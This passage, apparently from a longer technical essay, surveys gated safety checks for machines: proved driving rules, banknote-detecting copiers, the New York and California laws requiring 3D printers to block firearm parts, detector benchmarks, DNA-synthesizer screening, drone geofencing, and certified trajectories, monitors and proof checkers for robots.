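The main reply to these objections is that the alternatives offer weaker guarantees. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving, and suggest that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and every change to the software would require starting again. A proof about following distance doesn't establish that rate either, but it rules out one class of crash under stated assumptions,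 and it still holds after an update to the driving software if a separate checker enforces the distance.

Coverage can also grow one rule at a time. RSS needs a separate rule for each kind of situation, and Hasuo expects a complete set to take enormous effort. He proposes using the existing rules within a larger system. A complex controller drives until a rule's condition is about to fail, and a simple one then carries out the safe response. In situations without a rule, the complex controller operates on a best-effort basis. Each new rule adds protection without requiring earlier proofs to be repeated.

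A system can give a stronger guarantee while its assumptions hold and a weaker one afterwards. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, did this for a car that has to pull over. As long as the surrounding cars keep a constant speed, their rule guarantees both that the car avoids a collision and that it reaches its stopping place. If another car changes speed, the system falls back on the following-distance rule and no longer guarantees that the car will reach its stopping place. They proved both the stronger and the weaker guarantee and tested an implementation.

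## Printers and other devices that refuse prohibited outputs

Many color copiers refuse to copy banknotes, no matter who is using them. New York and California have passed laws meant to make 3D printers refuse to print gun parts. These machines don't require a proof, but they are meant to block a job based on what it would produce, as copiers have done for about three decades.

### Banknotes

Copiers recognize a banknote by a pattern of five small rings, each about a millimeter across, which designers repeat many times across the note. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, identified the pattern in 2002 while experimenting with a color copier that wouldn't copy banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation, after the euro and Orion. Designers often hide the rings in the artwork. On the US 20-dollar note they are the zeros in a scatter of small yellow 20s, and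 on a former British 20-pound note showing the composer Edward Elgar they were the heads of musical notes.

The check runs in the copier's firmware, the software built into the machine. It responds to the rings whether or not they are on money, so a plain sheet of paper with the pattern can also stop a copier. Some people have added the pattern to documents they don't want others to copy.

Image editors use a different check. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, an association of central banks and note printers, promotes a software module called the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which companies can build into their products. Adobe put it into a 2003 version of Photoshop, and users found out when the program refused to open their scans of banknotes. The group supplied the module without its source code, so outsiders had to experiment to learn what it did. Steven Murdoch, then also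 at Cambridge, and others found that it responded to a digital watermark rather than the rings. The watermark is a faint variation in the printed design that software can read but people don't notice. Users also reported that some printer drivers, the programs that translate a document for a printer, stopped partway down a banknote and printed the address of a website about the rules for reproducing money.

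The copier, the image editor and the printer driver can therefore each check for banknotes. Each check covers only its own product, so the one in Photoshop has no effect on a scan opened in another program.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much counterfeiting these checks prevent. US authorities reported that digitally produced notes rose from under 1% of the counterfeits they detected in 1995 to nearly 40% in 2002, which explains why central banks wanted the checks. The effect of the checks is hard to measure because central banks were also adding holograms, color-shifting ink and other features in those years, and because police count the forged notes they find, not the copies that machines refuse to make. The checks plausibly deter people who would copy a note on impulse.

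Detecting banknotes is unusually easy because the institutions that want the copies blocked also design the originals. They know every genuine note and can put a machine-readable mark on it. Guns made on 3D printers are harder to detect because the people who design them have no reason to mark their files.

### The New York and California laws

New York's governor signed the first law of this kind on May 27, 2026, as part of a budget bill listed in LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), which contains the text, defines blocking technology as measures that keep a printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers (the parts that hold a gun's firing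 mechanism), other major components, and devices that turn a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. The law covers machines that cut an object out of a block as well as those that build one up in layers.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, state agencies must convene a group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. The state has another nine months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without blocking technology starts a year after that. If everyone uses all the time allowed, counting from the signing, the ban would begin around May 2029. If the experts decide the technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue the rules that trigger the ban until the experts decide otherwise.

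The sales ban is in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). A gun-industry business that breaks the ban faces a civil penalty of 5,000 dollars per printer. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licenses may buy an unblocked printer only after the attorney general has checked the licenses and authorized the sale in writing.

California followed on September 26, 2026, with AB 2047, the California Firearm Printing Prevention Act. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), bars a printer from proceeding with a job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it wouldn't produce a firearm or a machine gun conversion device.

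The sales ban in the California law depends on ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards. Beginning no later than July 1, 2027, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum requirements, and the ban begins one year after that. A standard found on July 1, 2027 could therefore lead to a ban in July 2030, and one found just before the middle of 2029 could lead to a ban as late as 2032. If there is no standard by July 1, 2029, the department may stop checking, and the ban may never begin.

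TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* explains that owners of existing printers don't have to change them. Once the ban begins, though, they apparently won't be able to sell printers that lack blocking technology, unless the department creates an exception. The law makes it unlawful to "sell, offer for sale, or transfer for consideration" such a printer, and its only exception is for printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry.

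The bill was much stricter before the summer. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that lawmakers first planned for the state to certify detection algorithms. Later versions would have required manufacturers to attest that each model had one, with a public list of approved models due by June 2029. Lawmakers also planned to set fixed deadlines, allow civil suits against sellers, and make it a crime to disable the technology with intent to make firearms. Amendments removed all of these provisions. The department may still require manufacturers to certify their printers, but the final law sets no penalty of its own.

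Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that the August amendments broadened the law in one respect, by extending it to industrial machines, which earlier versions had largely exempted.

### Matching a library and classifying a shape

Neither law specifies how a printer should recognize a gun. *SAMS* (2026), a paper on securing 3D printing against tampered files, lists computer vision, an AI model and comparison with a database as possible methods for California. With these methods, a program either compares a print job with known gun designs or learns from examples what gun parts look like and judges each new shape.

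The simplest comparison uses file hashes, which are fingerprints computed with functions such as SHA-256. Hashing almost never blocks a harmless file, but it recognizes only exact copies. A better program compares shapes, so it can recognize a design after someone has altered the file, provided its library contains that design or a similar one. New York's law authorizes the state to build such a library, including scans of seized guns, and to share it with printer makers under safeguards against misuse.

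A trained classifier can in principle flag a gun part that no library contains, but it makes more mistakes about harmless objects. Adafruit, a company that sells electronics to hobbyists, argues that nobody can reliably detect firearms from geometry alone. 3D Printing Industry lists pipes, brackets, wheelchair parts and prosthetics among the objects that could cause false alarms. Better training can't fix some of these errors, because the same shape can have both harmless and prohibited uses, as with the steel tube that could become a pump or a pistol.

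*C3PO* (2018) had already described stopping print jobs in this way. It presented a database of images for training programs to recognize weapons during printing. In one version, the program works out the object's appearance from the printer's control file. In another, a camera above the printer records the object as it forms. Once the program recognizes a weapon, it sends the printer a command to stop. The second version needs no access to the file, but it wouldn't satisfy either state's law because printing starts before the program can check the object.

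Where the check runs also affects how well it can work. Before printing, a program called a slicer cuts a 3D model into thin layers and produces G-code, a long list of movements for the printer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives the example of a simple rectangular part whose file runs to 173,490 lines (EFF, 2026). Each line describes a small motion, such as moving between two points while pushing out plastic, and nothing in the list names the object. EFF argues that the computers in many printers are too weak to rebuild a shape from these movements and compare it with a library.

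Earlier versions of the California bill described two designs for blocking forbidden prints. The printer could run a gun detector in its firmware and reject forbidden jobs, or it could accept G-code only from one slicer that runs the detector. For the second design, EFF expects manufacturers to have the slicer sign its files cryptographically. The printer would then check only the signature and rely on the slicer's result that the object isn't a gun.

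### How well detectors perform

The most detailed test data come from Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, a project page that describes an experiment on 28 designs of a small part that converts a Glock handgun into a fully automatic weapon. The researchers altered the files in several ways that kept the part printable, producing about 9,200 prohibited shapes, and added about 4,400 harmless ones. They tested four detectors on roughly 4,000 prohibited and 1,000 harmless shapes that they had set aside.

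| Detector | AUC | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric signature | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| Neural network using images from many angles | 0.9989 | 119 ms |
| Neural network using points on the surface | 0.9938 | 46 ms |
| File hashing | 0.50 | 1 ms |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen prohibited file a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Hashing scored 0.5, the same as random guessing, because a changed file no longer matches any stored hash.

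The geometric signature did best. It is a set of numbers describing how the surface of an object would vibrate, somewhat like the overtones of a bell. Turning, moving or rescaling the object doesn't change these numbers. The signature's exact AUC was 0.99999809, which means that out of about 4 million pairs of one prohibited and one harmless shape, it ranked about 8 in the wrong order. It missed 2 of the 4,000 prohibited shapes and blocked none of the 1,000 harmless ones.

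These results refute the claim that software can't recognize gun parts at all. They don't fully support the Columbia researchers' broader conclusion that "the technology is there". The 4,000 prohibited shapes are disguised versions of only 28 designs, and the detectors learned from that same catalog. The researchers say that a truly new design would go undetected, and they consider this the most likely way around such a system in practice. They also gave the detectors the complete 3D model at the slicer stage, so the detectors didn't have to reconstruct shapes from G-code.

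False alarms matter too, because nearly everything people print is harmless. Suppose people submit a million jobs, of which 100 are prohibited copies of known designs. Finding no false alarms in 1,000 tries is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the printers would refuse 3,000 harmless jobs to stop 100 prohibited ones. The researchers consider a rate below 0.01% necessary for deployment, which would still mean up to 100 wrong refusals, or about one for each correct refusal. They would need datasets 10 to 100 times larger to demonstrate such a rate. Their harmless test objects were ordinary scanned items and mechanical parts. Film props and toy guns, which EFF expects to cause false alarms, would probably be harder to classify correctly.

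Commercial products have even less public evidence behind them. Several bills cite a Spanish company's detector as proof that blocking is possible, but All3DP found only a 2024 press release about it. All3DP opposes the laws, yet concedes that detecting gun parts is probably technically possible.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that printed guns are spreading and that blocking them at the printer is easier than finding them afterwards. Everytown (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, found a 1,000% rise in recoveries of printed guns across 20 large US cities. In New York City, police recovered 33 at crime scenes in 2023 and 123 in 2024, according to Everytown figures reported by Michigan Public (2025). Columbia's page gives much higher numbers for the city, over 600 in 2022, so the two sources probably count different things.

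Police still recover few printed guns. CBS News reports that they recovered more than 300 across the country in 2024. In 2021 they recovered about 19,000 homemade guns without serial numbers, most assembled from kits. A blocking rule for printers would not affect kits, so its supporters are mainly betting that printed guns will become more common. To support its California bill, Everytown cites an 18-year-old in San Jose who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in his bedroom.

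The Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, first asked companies to act voluntarily. In March 2025 he wrote to the printer maker Creality and urged it to add safeguards (Davenport, 2025, *Manhattan DA calls on 3D printing companies*). His office and the police had also found hundreds of weapon files on Thingiverse, a large site where people share designs. According to ABC News (2025), Thingiverse strengthened its screening, and a later test by Bragg's office found that many of those files were gone. The files may still be on other sites, but removing them from a large one makes them harder to get, and no one's printer has to change.

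In *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, says his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work." He predicts that criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere, and that more aggressive detectors will block more innocent objects. But an employee of Physna, which sells geometric search software, calls the technology mature and ready for this use.

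Beyond detection errors, EFF expects manufacturers to use the rules to tie owners to their own software and materials, and it worries about what happens to a printer when its maker goes out of business. If printers can't do the comparison themselves, they may have to upload every design to a company's server. A scanner that detects guns could later detect trademarked parts, and a companion post, EFF (2026), adds that repressive governments could block symbols or tools of protest. Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, compares the laws with digital rights management, the largely unsuccessful effort to stop general-purpose computers from copying music and films. EFF also objected to making it a crime to disable the technology, but California has since dropped that provision.

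The central disagreement is about who could still print a gun under such a law. Someone who downloads a popular file and presses "print" would probably fail if the printer's library is up to date, while a skilled designer would probably succeed. EFF argues that this difference won't last, because skilled designers publish their work and everyone else can download it. That seems right for people who closely follow the communities where designs are shared. It is less clear for a teenager acting on impulse, and newly published designs can be added to the library. No one has measured how many people fall into each group, so neither side can yet show what the laws would achieve.

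### DNA synthesizers and drones

A DNA synthesizer builds strands of DNA with a specified sequence. Most laboratories buy DNA from companies, many of which check the customer and compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A benchtop synthesizer moves production into the buyer's own laboratory, so the comparison has to run in the machine or on a server it connects to. In 2023 the US health department recommended that manufacturers build screening into these machines. A 2024 White House framework made screening a condition of purchases made with federal research money, but an executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing it.

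Chance matches are less of a problem for DNA than for plastic parts. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 DNA letters, so a harmless sequence of that length will practically never match a dangerous one by chance. False alarms come instead from biological causes, such as harmless organisms that share genes with dangerous relatives. A vaccine laboratory may also have a good reason to make part of a virus. The screening service SecureDNA handles such cases with digitally signed exemptions, similar to the signatures that Omohundro proposed.

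DNA screening has gaps similar to those in gun detection. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known harmful proteins in ways that some screening programs missed. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. This was a large improvement, but it came only after someone had found the weakness and told the companies.

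For years, drones made by the Chinese company DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used a simpler check. They compared their position with a stored map and would not take off in restricted areas, such as those around major airports. Pilots with permission to fly there had to ask DJI to unlock the drone. DJI replaced these zones with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, first in much of Europe in 2024 and then in the United States in January 2025. It argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and don't require manufacturers to block it. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, publicly criticized the change as a major shift in drone safety.

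DJI withdrew its check of a drone's position against a map because the law didn't require it and the refusals inconvenienced customers. The technology hadn't failed, since this comparison is far easier than recognizing a gun part. Any manufacturer of a device that refuses its owner's commands has the same incentive to remove the check, which is the best argument for requiring such checks by law.

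### Unfamiliar designs

AB 2047 would make a printer hold every job until a detection program had cleared it, much as a proof gate holds a command until a valid certificate arrives. If the detector crashed, the printer would have to refuse to print. But when a working detector checks a design it has never seen, it clears the job if it finds nothing suspicious, whereas a proof gate refuses it.

The simplest detector scores each job by its resemblance to known gun parts, and the printer refuses any job that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disguised parts but also blocks more harmless objects. Clearing a job means only that it doesn't look enough like a known gun part to be refused. The law requires a determination that the file would not produce a firearm, which is a much stronger claim.

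Formal proof could still make such a printer more reliable. An engineer could prove that the printer's software never starts a job that scores above the threshold, or that turning an object on its side never changes its score. Neither proof would make the score a more accurate measure of whether the object is a gun part.

A proof gate would need a specification of what counts as a gun part, and shape alone isn't enough to define one. A stricter printer could accept only objects on an approved list. That would suit a dental laboratory, which makes a few kinds of product and could have its design software sign each file, but not a hobbyist who bought a printer to make new things. The list would also fail if someone could assemble a weapon from approved pieces or alter the firmware to ignore it.

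A device can rely on a blacklist when the prohibited outputs are few and known, as banknotes are, or on a list of approved outputs when the permitted ones are few and known. People keep designing both new weapons and new harmless objects for 3D printers, so either list will always be incomplete for them.

Human reviewers could check the designs that neither list covers. Decker estimates that there are more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. If each owner submitted one new design a week and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 250,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 6,250 people. The reviewers would see everything people wanted to print and would still have to guess what each tube was for.

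## Certifying a command, a trajectory or a whole controller

A certificate can cover a single command, a trajectory (a planned motion that may last several seconds), or everything a controller will ever do. A 3D printer can take several minutes to check a job before starting, but a robot arm typically needs a new command every few milliseconds, so its designer must make the checks very fast or have each certificate cover more motion.

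| Unit | Time of the proof | Checks by the device | Validity | Left to run-time checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | During operation, or once at the factory as a general rule | Every control cycle | One cycle plus the permitted delay | Whether the machine still behaves like the model |
| Trajectory | Just before the motion | Once per trajectory | Until a stated time, by which the machine must have stopped | Whether the machine keeps to the plan and the surroundings match the map |
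| Whole controller | Before installation | Once, at loading | Until the controller, the machine or the specification changes | Whether the machine and its surroundings match the model |

### How much checking fits in a cycle

*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how an industrial robot's controller reads its sensors, computes a response and sends commands to the motors in each cycle. Software that regulates the current in an electric motor commonly runs 10,000 to 20,000 cycles a second. The joint controllers of a robot arm typically run 500 to 1,000, and the planner of a self-driving car about 10. Large AI models are slower. OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters released in 2024, produces about 6 actions a second on a high-end graphics card.

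At 1,000 cycles a second, all the work in a cycle has to finish within one millisecond. The linear certificate described earlier for a robot arm needs 25,000 multiplications. These would take 2.5 milliseconds on a chip that does 10 million a second, which is too slow, and 0.025 milliseconds on a chip that does a billion a second.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a checker for formal proofs that runs inside the Linux kernel. On a server, it checked 98.6% of the certificates in about 12 to 13 microseconds each, and the rest, which were larger, took a median of 55. A joint controller that took 13 microseconds to check each command would use 1.3% of its one-millisecond cycle. A motor-current loop running 20,000 times a second has only 50 microseconds per cycle, so a small certificate would use about a quarter of it and many of the larger ones wouldn't fit. These timings are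 only a rough guide to machinery, because the certificates concern the arithmetic of short programs and a robot's processor is usually slower than a server.

A device with deadlines also has to limit how long its slowest check can take. Keel limits its steps in proportion to the certificate's size, and rejects the certificate if it runs out of steps. Cai and colleagues proved that Keel always finishes within a time proportional to that size. A device could therefore fix its worst-case checking time in advance by refusing certificates above a certain size.

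Checking is therefore fast enough for most control loops above the motor-current loop. Finding a proof within a millisecond is much harder, so designers who want to check every command usually do the difficult reasoning beforehand.

### Single commands

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automated this approach. It starts with a safety proof about a model of the machine and derives a formula simple enough to evaluate in every cycle. The result is a runtime filter, because the controller supplies no certificate, but the filter's rule comes with a proof.

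Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. The controller sets a flow *f* of up to 1 liter per second in either direction, and it runs at least once every ε seconds. With *x* for the present level and *m* for the maximum, the model permits only flows with

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε.

If a 10-liter tank holds 9.95 liters and ε is 0.1 seconds, the limit is 0.5 liters per second. At the full 1 liter per second, the tank would overflow before the controller ran again.

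ModelPlex compares pairs of successive states. It checks that the flow was within its limits, that the new level equals the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time, and that no more than ε seconds passed. Monitoring the safety condition itself, that the level stays between 0 and *m*, would be simpler, but it would detect a violation only after the tank had overflowed.

Engineers who write such conditions by hand easily get them wrong. For example, the model resets its clock to zero at the start of each cycle, but the clock has moved on by the next reading, so a condition that included "clock = 0" would fail every time. ModelPlex starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old readings to the new ones. That statement involves differential equations and is too slow to evaluate on the machine, so a theorem prover reduces it to plain arithmetic in advance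 and proves each step. Whenever the readings satisfy the arithmetic condition, the safety proof about the model applies to what the machine has just done.

Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors this way:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. At 9.95 liters it rejects a flow of 1 liter per second, and a default action that has been proved safe replaces the command.
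- The model monitor compares successive readings. If the level was 9 liters and the flow was 0.5 for 0.1 seconds, the model predicts 9.05. A reading of 9.12 suggests a stuck valve or another source of water, and the safety proof may no longer apply.
- The prediction monitor allows for disturbances up to a stated size. If as much as 0.1 liters per second could leak in unnoticed, the limit at 9.95 liters drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

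The model monitor must allow some error, because real readings never match a prediction exactly. It also detects a fault only after the fault has affected the machine, so safety in the meantime depends on the prediction monitor's margin. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no margin is enough if the disturbance can be arbitrarily large. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors don't reveal their whole state.

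### Trajectories that end in a stop

A single command is hard to judge on its own when its safety depends on what the machine does next, as when a car turns left across oncoming traffic. A trajectory certificate covers the whole motion and a plan for stopping safely at any point along the way.

In 2020 Christian Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a method of this kind for road vehicles in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory. A separate verifier calculates everywhere other road users could go without breaking traffic rules and checks that the car would stay clear of those areas. It also prepares a fallback trajectory to safety, which the car follows if it can't verify its next move. In tests on critical situations recorded in city traffic, the car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other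 road users. Like the following-distance rule for self-driving cars, this guarantee doesn't cover a crash caused by someone who breaks the rules.

Pek's verifier did its own calculations. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, describe a planner called GeoDiff that has to produce a certificate along with each motion. It is designed for wheeled robots that must pass through a doorway, turn, and stop in a small space on the other side. The certificate contains

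- a digital fingerprint that ties it to one task and one set of observations;
- a division of the motion into short intervals, with no gaps between them;
- for each interval, evidence that every part of the robot stays clear of every obstacle, including while it brakes;
- limits on how far the robot may stray from the planned path and on the inputs to its motors;
- evidence that each segment ends in a state from which the next one may begin;
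- the region in which the robot could come to rest, which must lie inside the goal.

The certificate shows that part of the robot stays clear of an obstacle by giving a direction along which there is a gap between them. The checker measures both shapes along that direction and confirms the gap. It has to test only this one direction, though the planner may have to try many to find it.

The guarantee rests on six assumptions:

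1. The descriptions of the robot's body, movements and starting state include everything the real robot might do.
2. Its steering errors, delays and braking stay within stated limits.
3. The map of occupied space leaves nothing out until the certificate expires.
4. Errors that the certificate treats as shared really have a common cause.
5. The checker rounds its calculations in the cautious direction and covers the whole motion.
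6. Every movement and every stop ends within a known time, and the planning, driving and stopping all finish before the certificate expires.

The fourth assumption makes a large difference in tight spaces. In one of the paper's examples, the robot and an obstacle are 1 unit apart on the map, and a shared map error could shift both by up to 0.3. Each also has its own error, up to 0.08 for the robot and 0.07 for the obstacle. The shared error moves both by the same amount, so the gap is at least 1 − 0.08 − 0.07 = 0.85. If the checker treated the two shifts as unrelated, it could guarantee a gap of only 0.25.

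The third and sixth assumptions restrict where the method works. If planning takes 15 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s can cover 24 meters before the robot starts, so a map that accounts for this movement would have to mark most of a building as possibly occupied. GeoDiff's test tasks contain only walls, furniture and other fixed objects.

Zheng and colleagues took their main tasks from floor plans, scaled so that the median door was 0.9 meters wide. The robot measures 0.9 by 0.62 meters, so it has about 14 centimeters on either side when it drives straight through a door of that width. GeoDiff produced accepted certificates for the following numbers of the 139 tasks:

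| Permitted stopping error | Within 5 seconds | Within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 20 | 61 |
| 15 cm | 57 | 102 |

A baseline version of the planner, which applied the same rule about stopping inside the goal, certified 44 tasks at 5 centimeters and 15 seconds. GeoDiff reuses calculations that many candidate motions share, which alone raised the count to 55. It also repairs motions that fail only because the robot might stop slightly outside the goal, by shifting the last part of the motion and submitting it again. Repair alone raised the count to 50, and both together raised it to 61. With only 5 seconds, however, repair took time away from the search, and GeoDiff certified 20 tasks, compared with 22 using reuse alone.

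The researchers also had a simulated robot follow the certified routes. It collided twice in 710 runs, compared with 36 collisions for conventional navigation software. The comparison is biased in GeoDiff's favor, because 10 of the 28 floor-plan tasks had no certificate, and the robot presumably avoided collisions in those tasks by never setting off.

Both collisions happened on a task that had a certificate. The simulated robot followed the route but didn't reproduce the certified speeds and braking, so the second assumption was no longer justified. A gate that checks trajectories therefore has to send the complete certified motion to the faster control loops beneath it, and those loops have to carry it out within the stated limits.

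### The price of requiring a certificate

GeoDiff left 78 of the 139 tasks, or 56%, without a certificate at 5 centimeters and 15 seconds. Some of those tasks may have no safe solution under the stated uncertainties, so the gate would not necessarily have refused a safe motion in every case. For the same reason, 56% is only an upper limit on the share of solvable tasks that GeoDiff missed.

GeoDiff certified 61 tasks in 15 seconds, so at least those 61 have safe solutions if the assumptions hold. It certified only 20 in 5 seconds, so a robot with a 5-second deadline would have refused at least 41 tasks, or 29% of the total, that it could have done safely. The results for the two tolerances also show that in at least 41 tasks the robot could provably get through the door and stop within 15 centimeters of its target, but GeoDiff didn't find a proof for 5 centimeters in time.

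Zheng and colleagues also tried planners that weren't designed to produce certificates. The widely used planner Smac Lattice found routes for 119 of the 139 tasks, but only 13 of those routes received a certificate in time after conversion into GeoDiff's format. Another planner found 124 routes, and 2 of them passed.

Some of the 106 rejected Smac Lattice routes would probably have worked as originally planned, but the data don't show how many were safe and how many were dangerous. The planner looked for a clear path without considering all the places where the robot might come to rest. The converter also replaced the end of each route with a straight 25-centimeter segment, so the checker judged a somewhat different motion from the one the planner had proposed. The data do show that adding a certificate requirement to an existing planner can make it nearly useless, and that a planner built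 around the requirement can certify several times as many tasks.

A low refusal rate can also be a bad sign, because the gate may be letting unsafe actions through. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested a software gate that checks conditions in Lean before each action an AI agent takes on a computer's files, and chains the steps into a certificate for the whole sequence. The gate refused none of the harmless actions but blocked only 67% of the unsafe ones injected in the test, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The Lean gate let the other unsafe actions through because its conditions didn't cover them, so the proofs were correct but the specification was too weak. Koomullil works for a company in the field and tested the gate in a small, controlled setting.

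### Proofs about whole programs

A certificate can also cover a complete task. In *Towards Language-Based Verification of Robot Behaviors* (2011), Cowley and Taylor had a robot stack notched building blocks according to a short script. Such scripts can contain mistakes that an ordinary programming language doesn't catch, such as fetching a new block while the gripper still holds the last one. They gave each action a formal condition. Fetching a block uses up the fact "the gripper is empty" and produces the fact "the gripper holds a block", so a script that fetches twice in a row has no proof. Placing a block requires a proof that it won't overlap any block already there. The proof assistant Coq checks the whole script before the robot moves, and the expected state after each step is then used to check the sensor readings. The proof can't prevent the robot from dropping a block, but the robot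 can detect that the block is missing.

Scripts and models leave out the details of how a computer calculates. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, carried a safety proof all the way from a model of a robot to the machine code that runs on it. Their example is a robot driving down a corridor. With *d* for its distance from the nearest obstacle, *V* for its top speed and ε for the longest time between control cycles, the robot may choose any speed up to *V* if

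*d* ≥ ε*V*,

and otherwise it must stop. The model treats stopping as instantaneous, which Bohrer and colleagues justify by the robot's low speed relative to its braking power.

VeriPhy works in three steps:

1. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks a proof that the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex produces the monitors, and VeriPhy builds them into a small program together with a safe fallback action.
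3. VeriPhy translates the program into machine code with a compiler that has itself been proved correct.

The third step accounts for rounding. The proof is about exact real numbers, but most computers can't store some numbers, such as 0.1, exactly. VeriPhy therefore represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound, and lets the robot drive only if *d* ≥ ε*V* holds for all values within those bounds. Rounding can cause unnecessary stops, but it can't make the robot drive when *d* < ε*V*.

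The rule also blocks some safe commands. With a top speed of 0.5 m/s and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the robot must stop if it is less than 5 centimeters from an obstacle. At 4 centimeters, it couldn't move forward at 0.1 m/s, although it would travel only 1 centimeter before the next check. Using the chosen speed in place of *V* would allow this but would require a new proof.

Users of VeriPhy still have to trust the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a translation between them, the software that solves the arithmetic and a hand-written parser. The proof covers the small program that decides whether the robot may drive. The controller that chooses where to go can be written in any language and needs no proof, so users also have to trust that the small program's memory is protected from it.

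### Neural networks

A proof about a neural-network controller has to show that every command the controller could issue is safe. For the cart, the proof would have to show that, at every position and speed from which the cart can still stop, the network picks an acceleration that satisfies the inequality required of a single command.

Many networks consist of simple units that each add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, far too many to check one by one. Verification tools therefore calculate bounds on the network's output over a whole range of inputs, and split the range when the bounds are too loose.

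Suppose one unit outputs *s*, another outputs *s* − 1 (or zero when that is negative), and the network's command is the first output minus the second. The input *s* lies between 0 and 2, and the command must not exceed 1 m/s². If the tool bounds each unit separately, the first outputs at most 2 and the second at least 0. This gives a crude bound of 2 on the command, and the proof fails. If the tool instead splits the range at 1, it can show that the command equals *s* below that point and 1 above it, so the command never exceeds 1. Large networks may need millions of such splits.

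The size of network that tools can verify depends heavily on what they have to prove. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, where the task was to show that tiny changes to one picture don't change its label. Proving that a controller keeps a machine safe over time is harder, because small errors in the bounds can accumulate from step to step. In ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for verifying control systems, most benchmark controllers in rounds up to 2025 had between a few dozen and a few hundred units, and the machines they controlled had at most about a dozen state variables.

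OpenVLA's size puts it far beyond that range. Its camera input is also a problem, because a proof that the robot stops for people would need a formula that picks out exactly the images showing a person in the robot's path, and nobody has one.

### Checking once at loading

Keel was designed for programs that users load once and run many times. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, much like the packet filters for which Necula and Lee proposed proof-carrying code in 1996. The kernel analyzes each program first, but its analysis is crude. One example program fills an 800-byte buffer with two pieces of data. The first takes up *u* bytes, and the second at most 800 − *u*. The kernel tracks only that each size lies between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the total could reach 1,600 and rejects a safe program. It loses the connection between the two sizes, just as a checker does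 when it treats shared map errors as unrelated. A certificate of 33 steps and 852 bytes proves that the total never exceeds 800.

An earlier research extension to Linux already accepted such certificates, but nobody had verified its checker, about 5,000 lines of code. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. One of the checker's rules holds for ordinary whole numbers but fails in a computer's fixed-size arithmetic, where 64 × 2 stored in 8 bits can become −128. They used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as proof of any statement. In a proof-gated robot, the same bug would let a controller get any command approved.

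Keel comes with machine-checked proofs that it accepts only valid certificates and handles memory safely. The two largest proofs, which connect its code to a simpler mathematical description and establish its time limit, run to more than 65,000 lines. The AI systems Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write them, and Lean checked every one. Users still have to trust the C compiler and the part of the kernel that writes the statement to be proved. Keel was about 1.3 times as fast overall as the checker it replaces.

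### When the controller changes

Suppose a company retrains its robot's neural network every week. Retraining can change every weight, so a proof about last week's network doesn't apply to this week's. The company needs a new proof each time, and if it can't find one, it has to postpone the update or train the network again.

A command gate needs no new proof when the network changes, but the device must check commands continually. At 1,000 commands a second and 13 microseconds per check, a week of continuous operation takes about 2.2 hours of processor time, whereas a whole-controller certificate needs checking only once.

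Retraining can still make the robot less useful. Zheng and colleagues show that their checker's verdict on a given motion doesn't depend on which planner proposed it, yet it certified 61 tasks with the GeoDiff planner and 13 with Smac Lattice. A retrained network could propose motions that are harder to prove safe. The robot would be as safe as before but might stop much more often. The company should therefore measure how often the gate refuses the new network's commands before installing it.

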